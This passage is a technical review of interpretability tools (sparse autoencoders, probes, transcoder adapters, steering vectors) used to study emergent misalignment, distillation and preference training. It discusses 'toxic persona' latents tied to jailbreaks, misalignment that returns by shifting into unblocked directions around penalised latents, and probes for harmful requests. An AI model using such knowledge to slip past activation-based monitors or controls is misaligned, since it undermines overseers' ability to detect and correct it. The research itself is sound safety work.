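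They selected latents in four steps:

1. Run the models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and average each latent's strength over all tokens outside the system message.
2. Rank the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, find the greatest steering strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and measure misalignment at that strength.

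The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly ranked only tenth by increase. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

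This is good evidence that the direction affects misalignment, but it doesn't show that the latent is a natural unit of the model, because a different direction that overlapped with this one could have similar effects. Several of the other nine latents that most strongly controlled misalignment are about sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

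The ranking depends on the prompts even with the same SAE. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent fell to 58th place and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

What researchers find also depends on which end of the ranking they read. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the latents that had fallen most. The lowest-ranked latent fires strongly at the start of the assistant's messages. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Its label based on web documents was "instructional explanatory content", but OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" after examining its behaviour in chats. Researchers who looked only at the latents that rose would have missed the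 weakening of the model's usual character.

The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated Wang and colleagues' misaligned models from their aligned ones. The latent also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. They propose using it as an early warning. This is plausible, since misalignment did appear at higher shares of bad data, but a rise in the latent is not itself misaligned behaviour.

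### Repeating the method on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partly replicated the result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using SAEs trained on the chat models, with 131,072 latents each. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and computed the average change in activations just before the answer begins. They then ranked latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and this change, without using the encoder to measure the change.

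The top 200 latents included ones for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Erasing ten selected latents at one layer greatly reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it. In Llama, the ten latents had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.13 with the average change. If their directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11% of the squared length of that change. The named personas therefore seem to affect behaviour but describe only a small part of what fine-tuning changed. Many of the persona latents also rose, though less, after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

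Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three different seeds. Of the top 200 latents, 145 were the same across all three seeds for Llama, and 158 for Qwen. The SAE did not change between seeds, so this overlap shows only how much the top latents depend on the fine-tuning seed.

Changing the dictionary's training text did change the result. In a preliminary comparison of four SAEs for the same layer of Llama, the one trained only on pre-training text yielded far fewer misalignment-related latents than those trained with chat text. OpenAI's SAE was also trained only on pre-training text but did yield such latents, perhaps because it had 16 times as many latents and far more training data.

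Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied OpenAI's method to four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, which should cancel out changes due to the subject itself. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no apparent connection to alignment. The researchers therefore read the labels and chose about 30 latents per model for steering:

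| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate, steering | Highest misalignment rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

A latent's position in the ranking did not correlate with its steering effect. The labels were more useful. On three of the models, latents chosen for their suspicious labels produced average misalignment rates of 2.2 to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The counts in the table cover only latents with suspicious labels, so they aren't estimates of how many latents can cause misalignment.

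For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs with a different ranking rule. Three of their four successful Llama latents and one of their Qwen latents also appeared in the earlier study. The same latent can therefore be selected under different ranking rules, at least within one dictionary. The names given to latents are less stable. For example, the later study calls Llama latent 130649 "Propagandistic Praise", while the earlier one describes it as detecting grandiose and supremacist language.

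### Directions that need no dictionary

Computing a mean-difference direction doesn't require choosing a dictionary. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues computed one in 2025 by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the aligned model made it misaligned, and erasing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. Fine-tuning on different narrow datasets produced nearly the same direction.

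In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used similar directions to look for the components responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) by how far each head moved the original model's activations towards that copy's direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

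Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's reduced misalignment:

| Training data | Before replacement | After replacement | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 16.0 (5.6 to 27.1) | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 38.2 (25.7 to 50.0) | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 30.6 (19.4 to 42.4) | 42.6% |

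The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the effect is specific to the selected heads. However, the test used only nine prompts. The three directions also came from the same example answers, all written by the medical copy, which could make the directions more alike.

Researchers can also define a direction in advance. Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen and colleagues, 2025) are directions for traits such as evil or dishonesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's shift along such a vector and how much the model expressed the trait, and that they proposed using the vectors to identify suspicious training data.

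Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a limit to this use. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on two types of data about false facts. One came from instructing a model to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first type caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but both had similar readings on all eight persona vectors. The vectors detected that the data was false but did not show how much misalignment it would cause. A measurement that doesn't use a dictionary avoids one source of arbitrariness, but it can still capture the wrong property.

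Cao, Lou and colleagues avoided choosing a trait. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on identical prompts and averaged the difference in activations:

v = mean(h_tuned − h_base)

Cao and colleagues added v, a vector from insecure-code training, to the original Qwen3.5-27B. This increased harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, and low-rank versions of v, restricted to a few directions, kept much of the effect. However, the tests used harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment usually concerns harmful answers to innocent questions. Earlier work they cite also found that even random vectors can weaken refusals, so some of the increase may not be specific to v.

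A direction computed before fine-tuning can also still work afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an honesty vector from the original Llama 3.3 70B reduced misaligned answers in a fine-tuned copy from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. However, the result shows only that the old direction still works, which could be true even if the honesty direction had rotated. After a 45-degree rotation, it would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original.

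### Blocking twenty latents during training

If a few latents fully captured emergent misalignment, keeping them from changing should prevent it permanently. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in *BLOCK-EM*, using Llama 3.1 8B and a public SAE for layer 20. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice and used steering to select 20 latents that could both cause and reduce misalignment.

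They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty. If z₀ is a latent's strength in the original model and z its strength in the model being trained, the penalty for each token is

λ [Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)²]

The first sum covers latents that had risen in the misaligned model, and the second covers those that had fallen. Changes in the opposite direction incur no penalty.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the training data came from other domains. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give most of the bad advice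 they were trained on. Penalising random latents did not have this effect.

These results are for one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, so changes in later layers weren't needed to get around the block. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation, so the relevant signal was still passing through that layer.

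Repeating the search on the model where misalignment had returned found new latents at layer 20 that could steer it. Blocking these along with the original 20 latents kept misalignment lower during long training. Misalignment had probably returned through other directions at the same layer.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let m be a direction that causes misalignment, and let a blocked latent read the activation along a direction a, where both have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Training can't increase the component along a, but it can move the activation along

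u = (m − 0.6a)/0.8

This direction is perpendicular to a and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with m. Moving 1.25 along u therefore adds 1 to the component along m without changing the blocked latent's reading.

The return of misalignment shows that the 20 latents are an incomplete measure of it, since a model can become misaligned while their readings stay near the original values. But the penalty pushed training away from using these latents, so they may be more informative in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty.

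Ustaomeroglu and Qu think the latents themselves are less likely to have changed meaning, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. As with refusal, though, reconstruction can be good on average even when one direction has changed.

### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for a persona-like structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the change in the description of the speaker.

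For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so strong overlap doesn't by itself indicate a persona. However, the shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.182.

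The behavioural results for insecure code were much less clear. Nadaf collected 400 answers to eight questions from the original model and from each fine-tuned version:

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 1.8 to 5.2% |
| Fine-tuned on educational versions of the code | 4.5 to 8.0% |

Models fine-tuned on the educational versions, which should have prevented the effect, gave misaligned answers at least as often as those fine-tuned on insecure code. These rates correspond to between 7 and 32 answers out of 400. They are less certain than rates from 400 independent answers would be, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Even if the answers were independent, the original model's zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%. The experiment shows that fine-tuning increased misaligned answers,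 but not that insecure code increased them more than its educational version did.

Nadaf therefore relies mainly on how much probability the model gives to misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. On this measure, the first training step on insecure code had a slightly more harmful effect than the first step on educational code in 69% of 75 prompt groups. But a step on ordinary chat data had an even more harmful effect, so this measure isn't specific to misalignment either.

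The evidence for the subspace is stronger in models with more misalignment. In one set of fine-tuning runs, 27.7% of answers were misaligned (95% interval 21.3 to 34.6). Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. The random control is a weak test, because a few random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain very little of a typical activation. Removing the original subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

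Adding the subspace to the original model caused misalignment, which rose with the strength of the addition to 45.4%, with almost no loss of coherence. A random vector had no such effect. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only 36% (interval 16.6 to 51.9). Most of the misalignment either depended on other directions by then or persisted despite this weaker intervention.

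Details of the training data can also change the behaviour that these methods are meant to explain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, a few safe examples seemed to realign the model and make it resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Sudden changes of direction in the trained weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

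### What depends on the dictionary

Wang and colleagues' SAE, Soligo and colleagues' mean differences and Nadaf's subspace all support the claim that emergent misalignment involves persona-like directions the model already had. Nadaf's experiment is the most direct evidence that these directions existed beforehand, because the subspace came from a model with no harmful fine-tuning. A frozen SAE is weaker evidence because it can't be used to tell whether a feature is new. However, Nadaf's model had already had chat training, so its subspace may not date from pre-training.

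Despite this agreement, the methods may have identified different directions. They were applied to different models, prompts and layers, and BLOCK-EM suggests that several directions in one layer can produce misalignment. It is safer to conclude that persona-like directions contribute to the effect than that a single "misalignment direction" explains it.

The number, names and ranking of the latents have much less support. OpenAI's final ten latents came from one dictionary and a cutoff the researchers chose, and BLOCK-EM used 20 latents from a different dictionary. A larger dictionary could split the toxic persona latent into several latents for different kinds of villain, each with a smaller increase in activation. A smaller dictionary could combine the toxic persona and sarcasm in one latent.

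None of these studies seems to have repeated the latent ranking on the same model with an SAE of another size or seed. Arditi and Chen came closest by comparing SAEs trained on different texts, and the choice of SAE affected how many relevant latents they found. Repeating their analysis with a new SAE seed would show which of the ten Llama latents reappear. If few do, a further test could check whether the new latents span a similar subspace, as unstable latents sometimes do.

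## Distillation and preference training measured with transcoders and probes

An SAE describes everything in a model's activations, so most of its latents have little to do with fine-tuning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* instead trains a dictionary only on the difference between two models. The researchers take the fine-tuned model, called the target, and replace each MLP block with two parts that run side by side: the base model's block and a sparse transcoder T, called the adapter. Each layer then computes

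h′ = h + Attention_target(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

Training changes only T. The loss penalises differences from the target's activations and next-token probabilities, and includes a sparsity penalty on T's latents.

The researchers trained adapters for two pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after distillation on transcripts by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. The training text was 50,000 transcripts written by QwQ-32B. For the smaller pair, they measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the target's:

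| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid (target with the base model's MLP blocks, no adapter) | 28.5% |
| Adapter, 0.1 active latents per token | 13.6% |
| Adapter, 10 active latents per token | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLP blocks fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row is a practical limit because that model used similar text without a sparsity constraint. The adapters come close to that limit with far fewer active latents than the 20 to 200 that ordinary transcoders use. On the larger pair, they also nearly match the target's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

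### How much of the difference concerns reasoning

The researchers looked more closely at an adapter for the smaller pair with 1.4 active latents per token. GPT-5-mini sorted the adapter's latents into categories by the texts on which they fire and the tokens they promote. About 48% concerned general language, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and 9% concerned typical reasoning-model behaviour, such as hesitating or checking an answer. The same classifier put only about 3% of ordinary MLP neurons in the reasoning category, in both the base model and the target, a baseline that Chopra's category shares lacked.

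Removing the reasoning latents shortened the average answer by 61% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the language latents, of which there were five times as many, shortened answers by 31% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The paper emphasises that the language and technical latents affect accuracy more than length. This is true only in comparison with the reasoning latents, which had the largest effect on both length and accuracy.

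The best-supported result concerns hesitation. The researchers selected 4,812 latents that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire only on the formatting around the prompt, together 2.5% of the adapter's 229,376 latents. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers, while accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks. Subtracting half of these latents' output from the target model itself also shortened its answers, so the effect isn't limited to the adapter's imitation of that model.

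The number of hesitation latents is less informative, because an average of about 170 per layer for four words suggests a lot of feature splitting, and a smaller dictionary might have far fewer. The researchers varied the sparsity but report only one dictionary size for each pair and no second seed. They expect splitting and absorption to affect adapters too, but did not study either closely. The 48%, 37% and 9% shares therefore come from one adapter, and nobody has tested whether another adapter would give similar shares.

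### Changed computation and changed activations

An adapter measures something different from an SAE. Let x_b and x_t be an MLP block's inputs in the base and target models. The change in the block's output has two parts:

MLP_t(x_t) − MLP_b(x_b) = [MLP_t(x_t) − MLP_b(x_t)] + [MLP_b(x_t) − MLP_b(x_b)]

The first bracket is the change in what the block computes from a given input, and the second is the change the block inherits from earlier layers. An SAE or probe on the output measures the sum, while an adapter is meant to capture only the first.

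Suppose the blocks in both models double their input, and fine-tuning an earlier layer has raised that input from 1 to 1.5. The output rises from 2 to 3, which an SAE could detect, but the adapter adds nothing. Now suppose the target's block triples its input instead, and the input has fallen from 1.5 to 1. The output is 3 in both models, so an SAE would detect no change, but the adapter must add 1, since doubling 1 gives only 2.

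An adapter latent can fire on a concept even when the model has learned nothing new about it and only writes an existing signal differently. Suppose the base block writes (1, 0) when it reads "derivative", and the target's block writes the same signal rotated by 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.5). The adapter must supply the difference, (−0.13, 0.5), so one of its latents will fire on "derivative". The paper acknowledges that it can't separate such cases from new computation. Such cases could account for some of the many language and technical latents.

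The adapter also has no latents for changes in attention, because attention comes from the target. The hybrid, which shares the target's attention and embeddings, disagrees with the target much less than the base model does (28.5% against 39.2%), so changes the adapter doesn't capture affect the output. The researchers take the hybrid's short answers and low accuracy as evidence that such changes can't produce reasoning by themselves. This is probably right, but combining weights from two models can also damage the resulting model, and 32% of the hybrid's answers degenerated into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the target's. The paper doesn't report the reverse hybrid, with the target's MLP blocks and the base model's attention, so the hesitation latents may work only because attention has changed too.

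### Frozen and refitted probes

To measure how a model has changed, researchers can fit a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the successor. This frozen probe tests whether the old direction still predicts the label. They can also train a refitted probe on the successor's activations to test whether any direction predicts it.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the two on four base models and their successors. The probes had to separate 200 unsafe requests from 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Each probe read the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens, and Tsatsos tested it on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher reading than a random safe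 one. The results for the distilled successors were:

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column shows the angle between the two models' safety directions, each computed as the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. On Llama, distillation appears to make harmful requests slightly harder to detect with the frozen probe but easier with the refitted one. Both differences are about as large as the uncertainty.

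Suppose a signal of strength 1 points along (1, 0) in the base model, then rotates by 30 degrees to (0.87, 0.5). A frozen probe along (1, 0) now reads cos 30°, or 0.87, while a probe refitted along the new direction still reads 1. The frozen probe's reading falls by 13% even though the signal is as strong as before.

The measured loss was smaller than a pure rotation would predict. If both groups of prompts are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between their average scores in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A pure rotation of 34.9 degrees would multiply d by 0.82 and lower the first model's AUC from 0.878 to about 0.83, but the measured AUC fell only to 0.875. Across the four families, the frozen probe kept 88 to 98% of the refitted probe's separation, compared with predictions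 of 82 to 86%. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory. One possible reason for it is that part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect the probe's score.

The angle also can't distinguish a signal that turned from one that grew. A signal that changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.58) is 30 degrees from its old direction, but the frozen probe still reads 1 and a refitted probe can use the extra component. The results for the two larger Qwen models look more like growth, since the frozen probe did about as well as before and the refitted one did slightly better.

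Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most rotated by amounts similar to those found for safety. One of the model pairs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, was also used in the adapter study. Such widespread rotation makes it more plausible that many adapter latents only correct the direction of signals already in the original model.

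A probe's scores can shift even when its AUC is stable. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so raising every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold. On a second dataset, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%, although their AUC changed by at most 0.042.

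### The same rotation in a frozen SAE

As noted earlier, a frozen SAE can show a rotated feature as one feature weakening and another appearing. Other thresholds or directions give other results. Suppose a dictionary contains latents a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the signal turns by 30 degrees as before. Another dictionary contains a and a latent c = (0.87, 0.5), and its encoder keeps only the strongest latent:

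| Dictionary | Code before | Code after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, thresholds of 0.6 | a = 1 | a = 0.87 | One feature weakened |
| a and b, thresholds of 0.4 | a = 1 | a = 0.87, b = 0.5 | One weakened, one appeared |
| a and b, thresholds of 0.9 | a = 1 | No active latents | One feature disappeared |
| a and c, strongest only | a = 1 | c = 1 | One feature replaced another |

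A probe has no thresholds or competing latents, so a frozen dictionary's codes will probably change more than a frozen probe's readings, though Tsatsos did not test an SAE.

One remedy is to train the dictionary on both models' activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trains its dictionary on pooled activations from the base model and every checkpoint. The dictionary can then include a signal's new direction, but a rotation may still appear as one latent falling and another rising. The paper's main finding is that latents for step breaks and other formatting rose while latents for problem content fell. That finding needs a check that the two groups aren't partly the same signals in new directions. However, reinforcement learning may cause less rotation than distillation. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, the activations of models trained only with reinforcement learning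 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's.

Another remedy is to undo the rotation before encoding. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps, with an added constant, between models of different sizes. For fine-tuning, a map h_base ≈ P·h_tuned + c would give the frozen encoder a corrected code:

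z = σ(W_enc(P·h_tuned + c) + b_enc)

Chen and colleagues found that probes survived this mapping better than dictionaries did. A probe moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. But moving an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model doubled its unexplained variance, from 0.21 to 0.42. A model and its fine-tune should be easier to match, since their activations have the same number of dimensions. However, the map P could also remove real changes. If fine-tuning halved a feature's strength on every input, a freely fitted map would double it back, and the SAE would show no change. Restricting P to rotations would avoid this particular error.

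### One anchor latent under six training methods

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people or an automatic judge rated more highly. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods, which differ in how they turn ratings into a training signal. For each trained model, they refitted a probe at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The accuracies at the best layer were:

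| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

These results don't depend on a dictionary but may depend on the test data. The paper describes sampling answers from the "corresponding" version of the UltraFeedback dataset, and the methods were trained on different versions. If each model's probe also used its own version, some of KTO's advantage could come from easier examples. GRPO and PPO shared a version and still scored very differently, so the dataset version can't explain all the differences between methods.

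Sinha and colleagues attribute DPO's lower accuracy to harmful rotation. Rotation alone can't explain it, because a refitted probe would recover the signal in its new direction. The signal must also have become weaker or harder to separate from other variation.

They then used a frozen SAE, trained on each starting model, to follow one "anchor" latent through all six methods. The anchor was the latent with the highest mean activation, excluding special tokens and other template positions. This rule favours latents that activate strongly everywhere. If one latent has an activation of 5 on every answer, and another has 1 on preferred answers and 0 on rejected ones, the rule picks the first, which contains no information about preference.

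The paper states that the anchors were also chosen for relevance to preferences, but its table of results suggests otherwise. The same latent had the highest mean under every method, even when the SAE was applied to a layer far from the one it was trained on. For Llama, the same latent ranked first when an SAE trained on layer 11 was applied to layer 25. That would be surprising for a specific preference feature, but not for a latent that responds to a large component shared by most activations.

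The description of the SAE is also inconsistent. It gives a dictionary size of 4,096, but the three anchors are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, all too high for a dictionary of that size. It also gives 200,000 training tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 98 steps, but the learning rate was supposed to warm up over 100. Either the description is wrong or the SAE barely trained, and either way nobody could reproduce the anchors from the description.

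The main anchor result is that ORPO strongly suppressed the latent in Llama and Qwen. ORPO also damaged both models, lowering Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, and its learning rate was ten times DPO's. The lower latent strength may reflect this general damage, so it isn't good evidence that ORPO weakens preference features in particular. The study's crosscoders don't show which explanation is right, since about 95% of their latents never fired.

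### Answerability across datasets

A latent or probe can also fail because the text changes, even if the model doesn't. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model without fine-tuning it further. They studied answerability, which is whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to fit a linear probe and to find the best individual latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

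The probe was about 90% accurate on new questions from the same dataset, and the best latents were about 80% accurate. Results on other datasets were erratic. Some latents matched the probe on similar questions from another source but did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, although some latents did well. Fitting on the yes/no dataset instead made most results considerably worse.

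Every dataset had a latent that was more than 80% accurate, but often the original search hadn't found it. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but not on the others. A researcher who picks an "answerability latent" or trains a probe on one dataset and follows it through fine-tuning on another could therefore mistake a change in the text for a change in the model. Using identical texts before and after fine-tuning prevents this error, but doesn't show that the latent or probe measures answerability in general.

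### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Fixed in advance | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | The property, its labelled examples and its direction | Changes perpendicular to the direction; can't distinguish a turned signal from a weaker one |
| Refitted probe | The property and its labelled examples | Rotation; whether the model uses the information |
| Frozen SAE | The directions and the encoder's thresholds | Changes in the reconstruction error; can't identify a feature as new |
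| Transcoder adapter | The base MLP blocks, the target's attention, and the adapter's size and sparsity | Changes in attention; can't distinguish new computation from old outputs in new directions |

Agreement between instruments is most informative when they fail for different reasons. Readings from a frozen probe and a frozen SAE latent can both fall because the signal changed direction, so a fall in both is weak evidence that the model lost the signal. If a refitted probe's reading also falls, the evidence is much stronger. If the latent falls but both probes stay level, the cause is more likely the SAE's encoder, through its thresholds or feature absorption.

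An adapter helps locate a change, and removing its latents tests whether they affect behaviour. But finding many adapter latents about one subject doesn't show that the model represents the subject differently in any way that matters. If both probes for the subject are unchanged, the latents may only be correcting directions. Agreement between all the instruments would also be weaker evidence if they used the same narrow set of prompts, because the results could all reflect the same quirk of the text.

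No published study appears to have measured one fine-tuning run with a transcoder adapter, probes and an SAE. Sinha and colleagues combined refitted probes with a frozen SAE and crosscoders, but did not use an adapter or a frozen probe. The adapter results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor concern hesitation in long mathematical transcripts, while the probe results concern harm in short requests. Researchers could connect the two by fitting a hesitation probe on the distilled model, then checking whether the probe's output falls when they remove the 5,623 hesitation latents from the adapter.

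## Steering vectors decomposed by an SAE encoder

Researchers can compute a mean-difference direction without a dictionary, but the result is a few thousand unlabeled numbers. To interpret such a vector, several groups passed it through an SAE's encoder as if it were an ordinary activation and read the labels of the strongest latents. For steering vectors, these labels were misleading. The same problem can affect model diffing, because the average change caused by fine-tuning is also a difference between two sets of activations.

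### Making the vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a vector for corrigibility, which is the willingness to be corrected or modified. They used 290 multiple-choice questions, each with one corrigible answer and one that is not. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to users on a free plan and asks whether it consents. For each question x, they appended the letter of the corrigible answer (y₊) or of the other answer (y₋), recorded the activation h at that letter, and averaged the differences:

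v = (1/|X|) Σ [h(x, y₊) − h(x, y₋)]

Here |X| is the number of questions. The corrigible answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the difference between the letters themselves should average out.

Other unwanted differences may remain in the vector. For example, all the questions concern changes to a language model, so the vector could contain features for computing as well as for corrigibility. If an SAE could reveal the unwanted features, researchers could remove them and get a more precise vector.

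Earlier attempts had mixed results. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a set of research notes from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda (2024) examined a vector that makes GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. They found latents for weddings, but also latents for blank spaces. The blank-space latents appeared because the shorter prompt had been padded.

### The zero-vector test

Mayne and colleagues made their vector from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,384 latents and uses an average of 173 at a time. They then encoded a vector of zeros, which contains nothing and should therefore have no active latents. The table lists every latent that was among the five strongest for either vector:

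| Latent | Strength, corrigibility vector | Strength, zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | +5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | +0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least +11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | +0.61 |
| 15471 | at most 11.35 | 11.84 | −0.49 or lower |

The encoder computes σ(W_enc h + b_enc), which reduces to σ(b_enc) when h is zero. The zero vector's five strongest latents are therefore those with the largest biases. Four of them are also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector, so that vector's top latents are mostly ones with large biases.

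The last column shows what the steering vector itself contributed. Latent 12695 is not in the zero vector's top five, so its strength there was at most 10.74. The steering vector must therefore have raised it by at least 11.90, the largest contribution to any latent in the corrigibility list, yet the latent ranks only third.

Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second every time. For hallucination, latent 4888 had a strength of 81.73, which is 7.33 below its strength for the zero vector, so the hallucination vector lowers the latent that seems to be its main component. From the rankings alone, a researcher could easily conclude that all seven behaviours share two important features.

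Reversing the sign of a steering vector should reverse the conclusions, but it doesn't either. The reversed corrigibility vector would give latent 4888 a strength of 89.06 − 5.98 = 83.08, so this latent would almost certainly rank first for both corrigibility and its opposite.

### Why rescaling fails

Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, but lengthening them before encoding would make the result depend on an arbitrary multiplier. At ten times its original length, the corrigibility vector would contribute 59.8 to latent 4888 and raise the latent's strength to about 149. The hallucination vector, lengthened by the same factor, would contribute −73.3 and leave a strength of about 16. At thirteen times its original length, the latent would be inactive.

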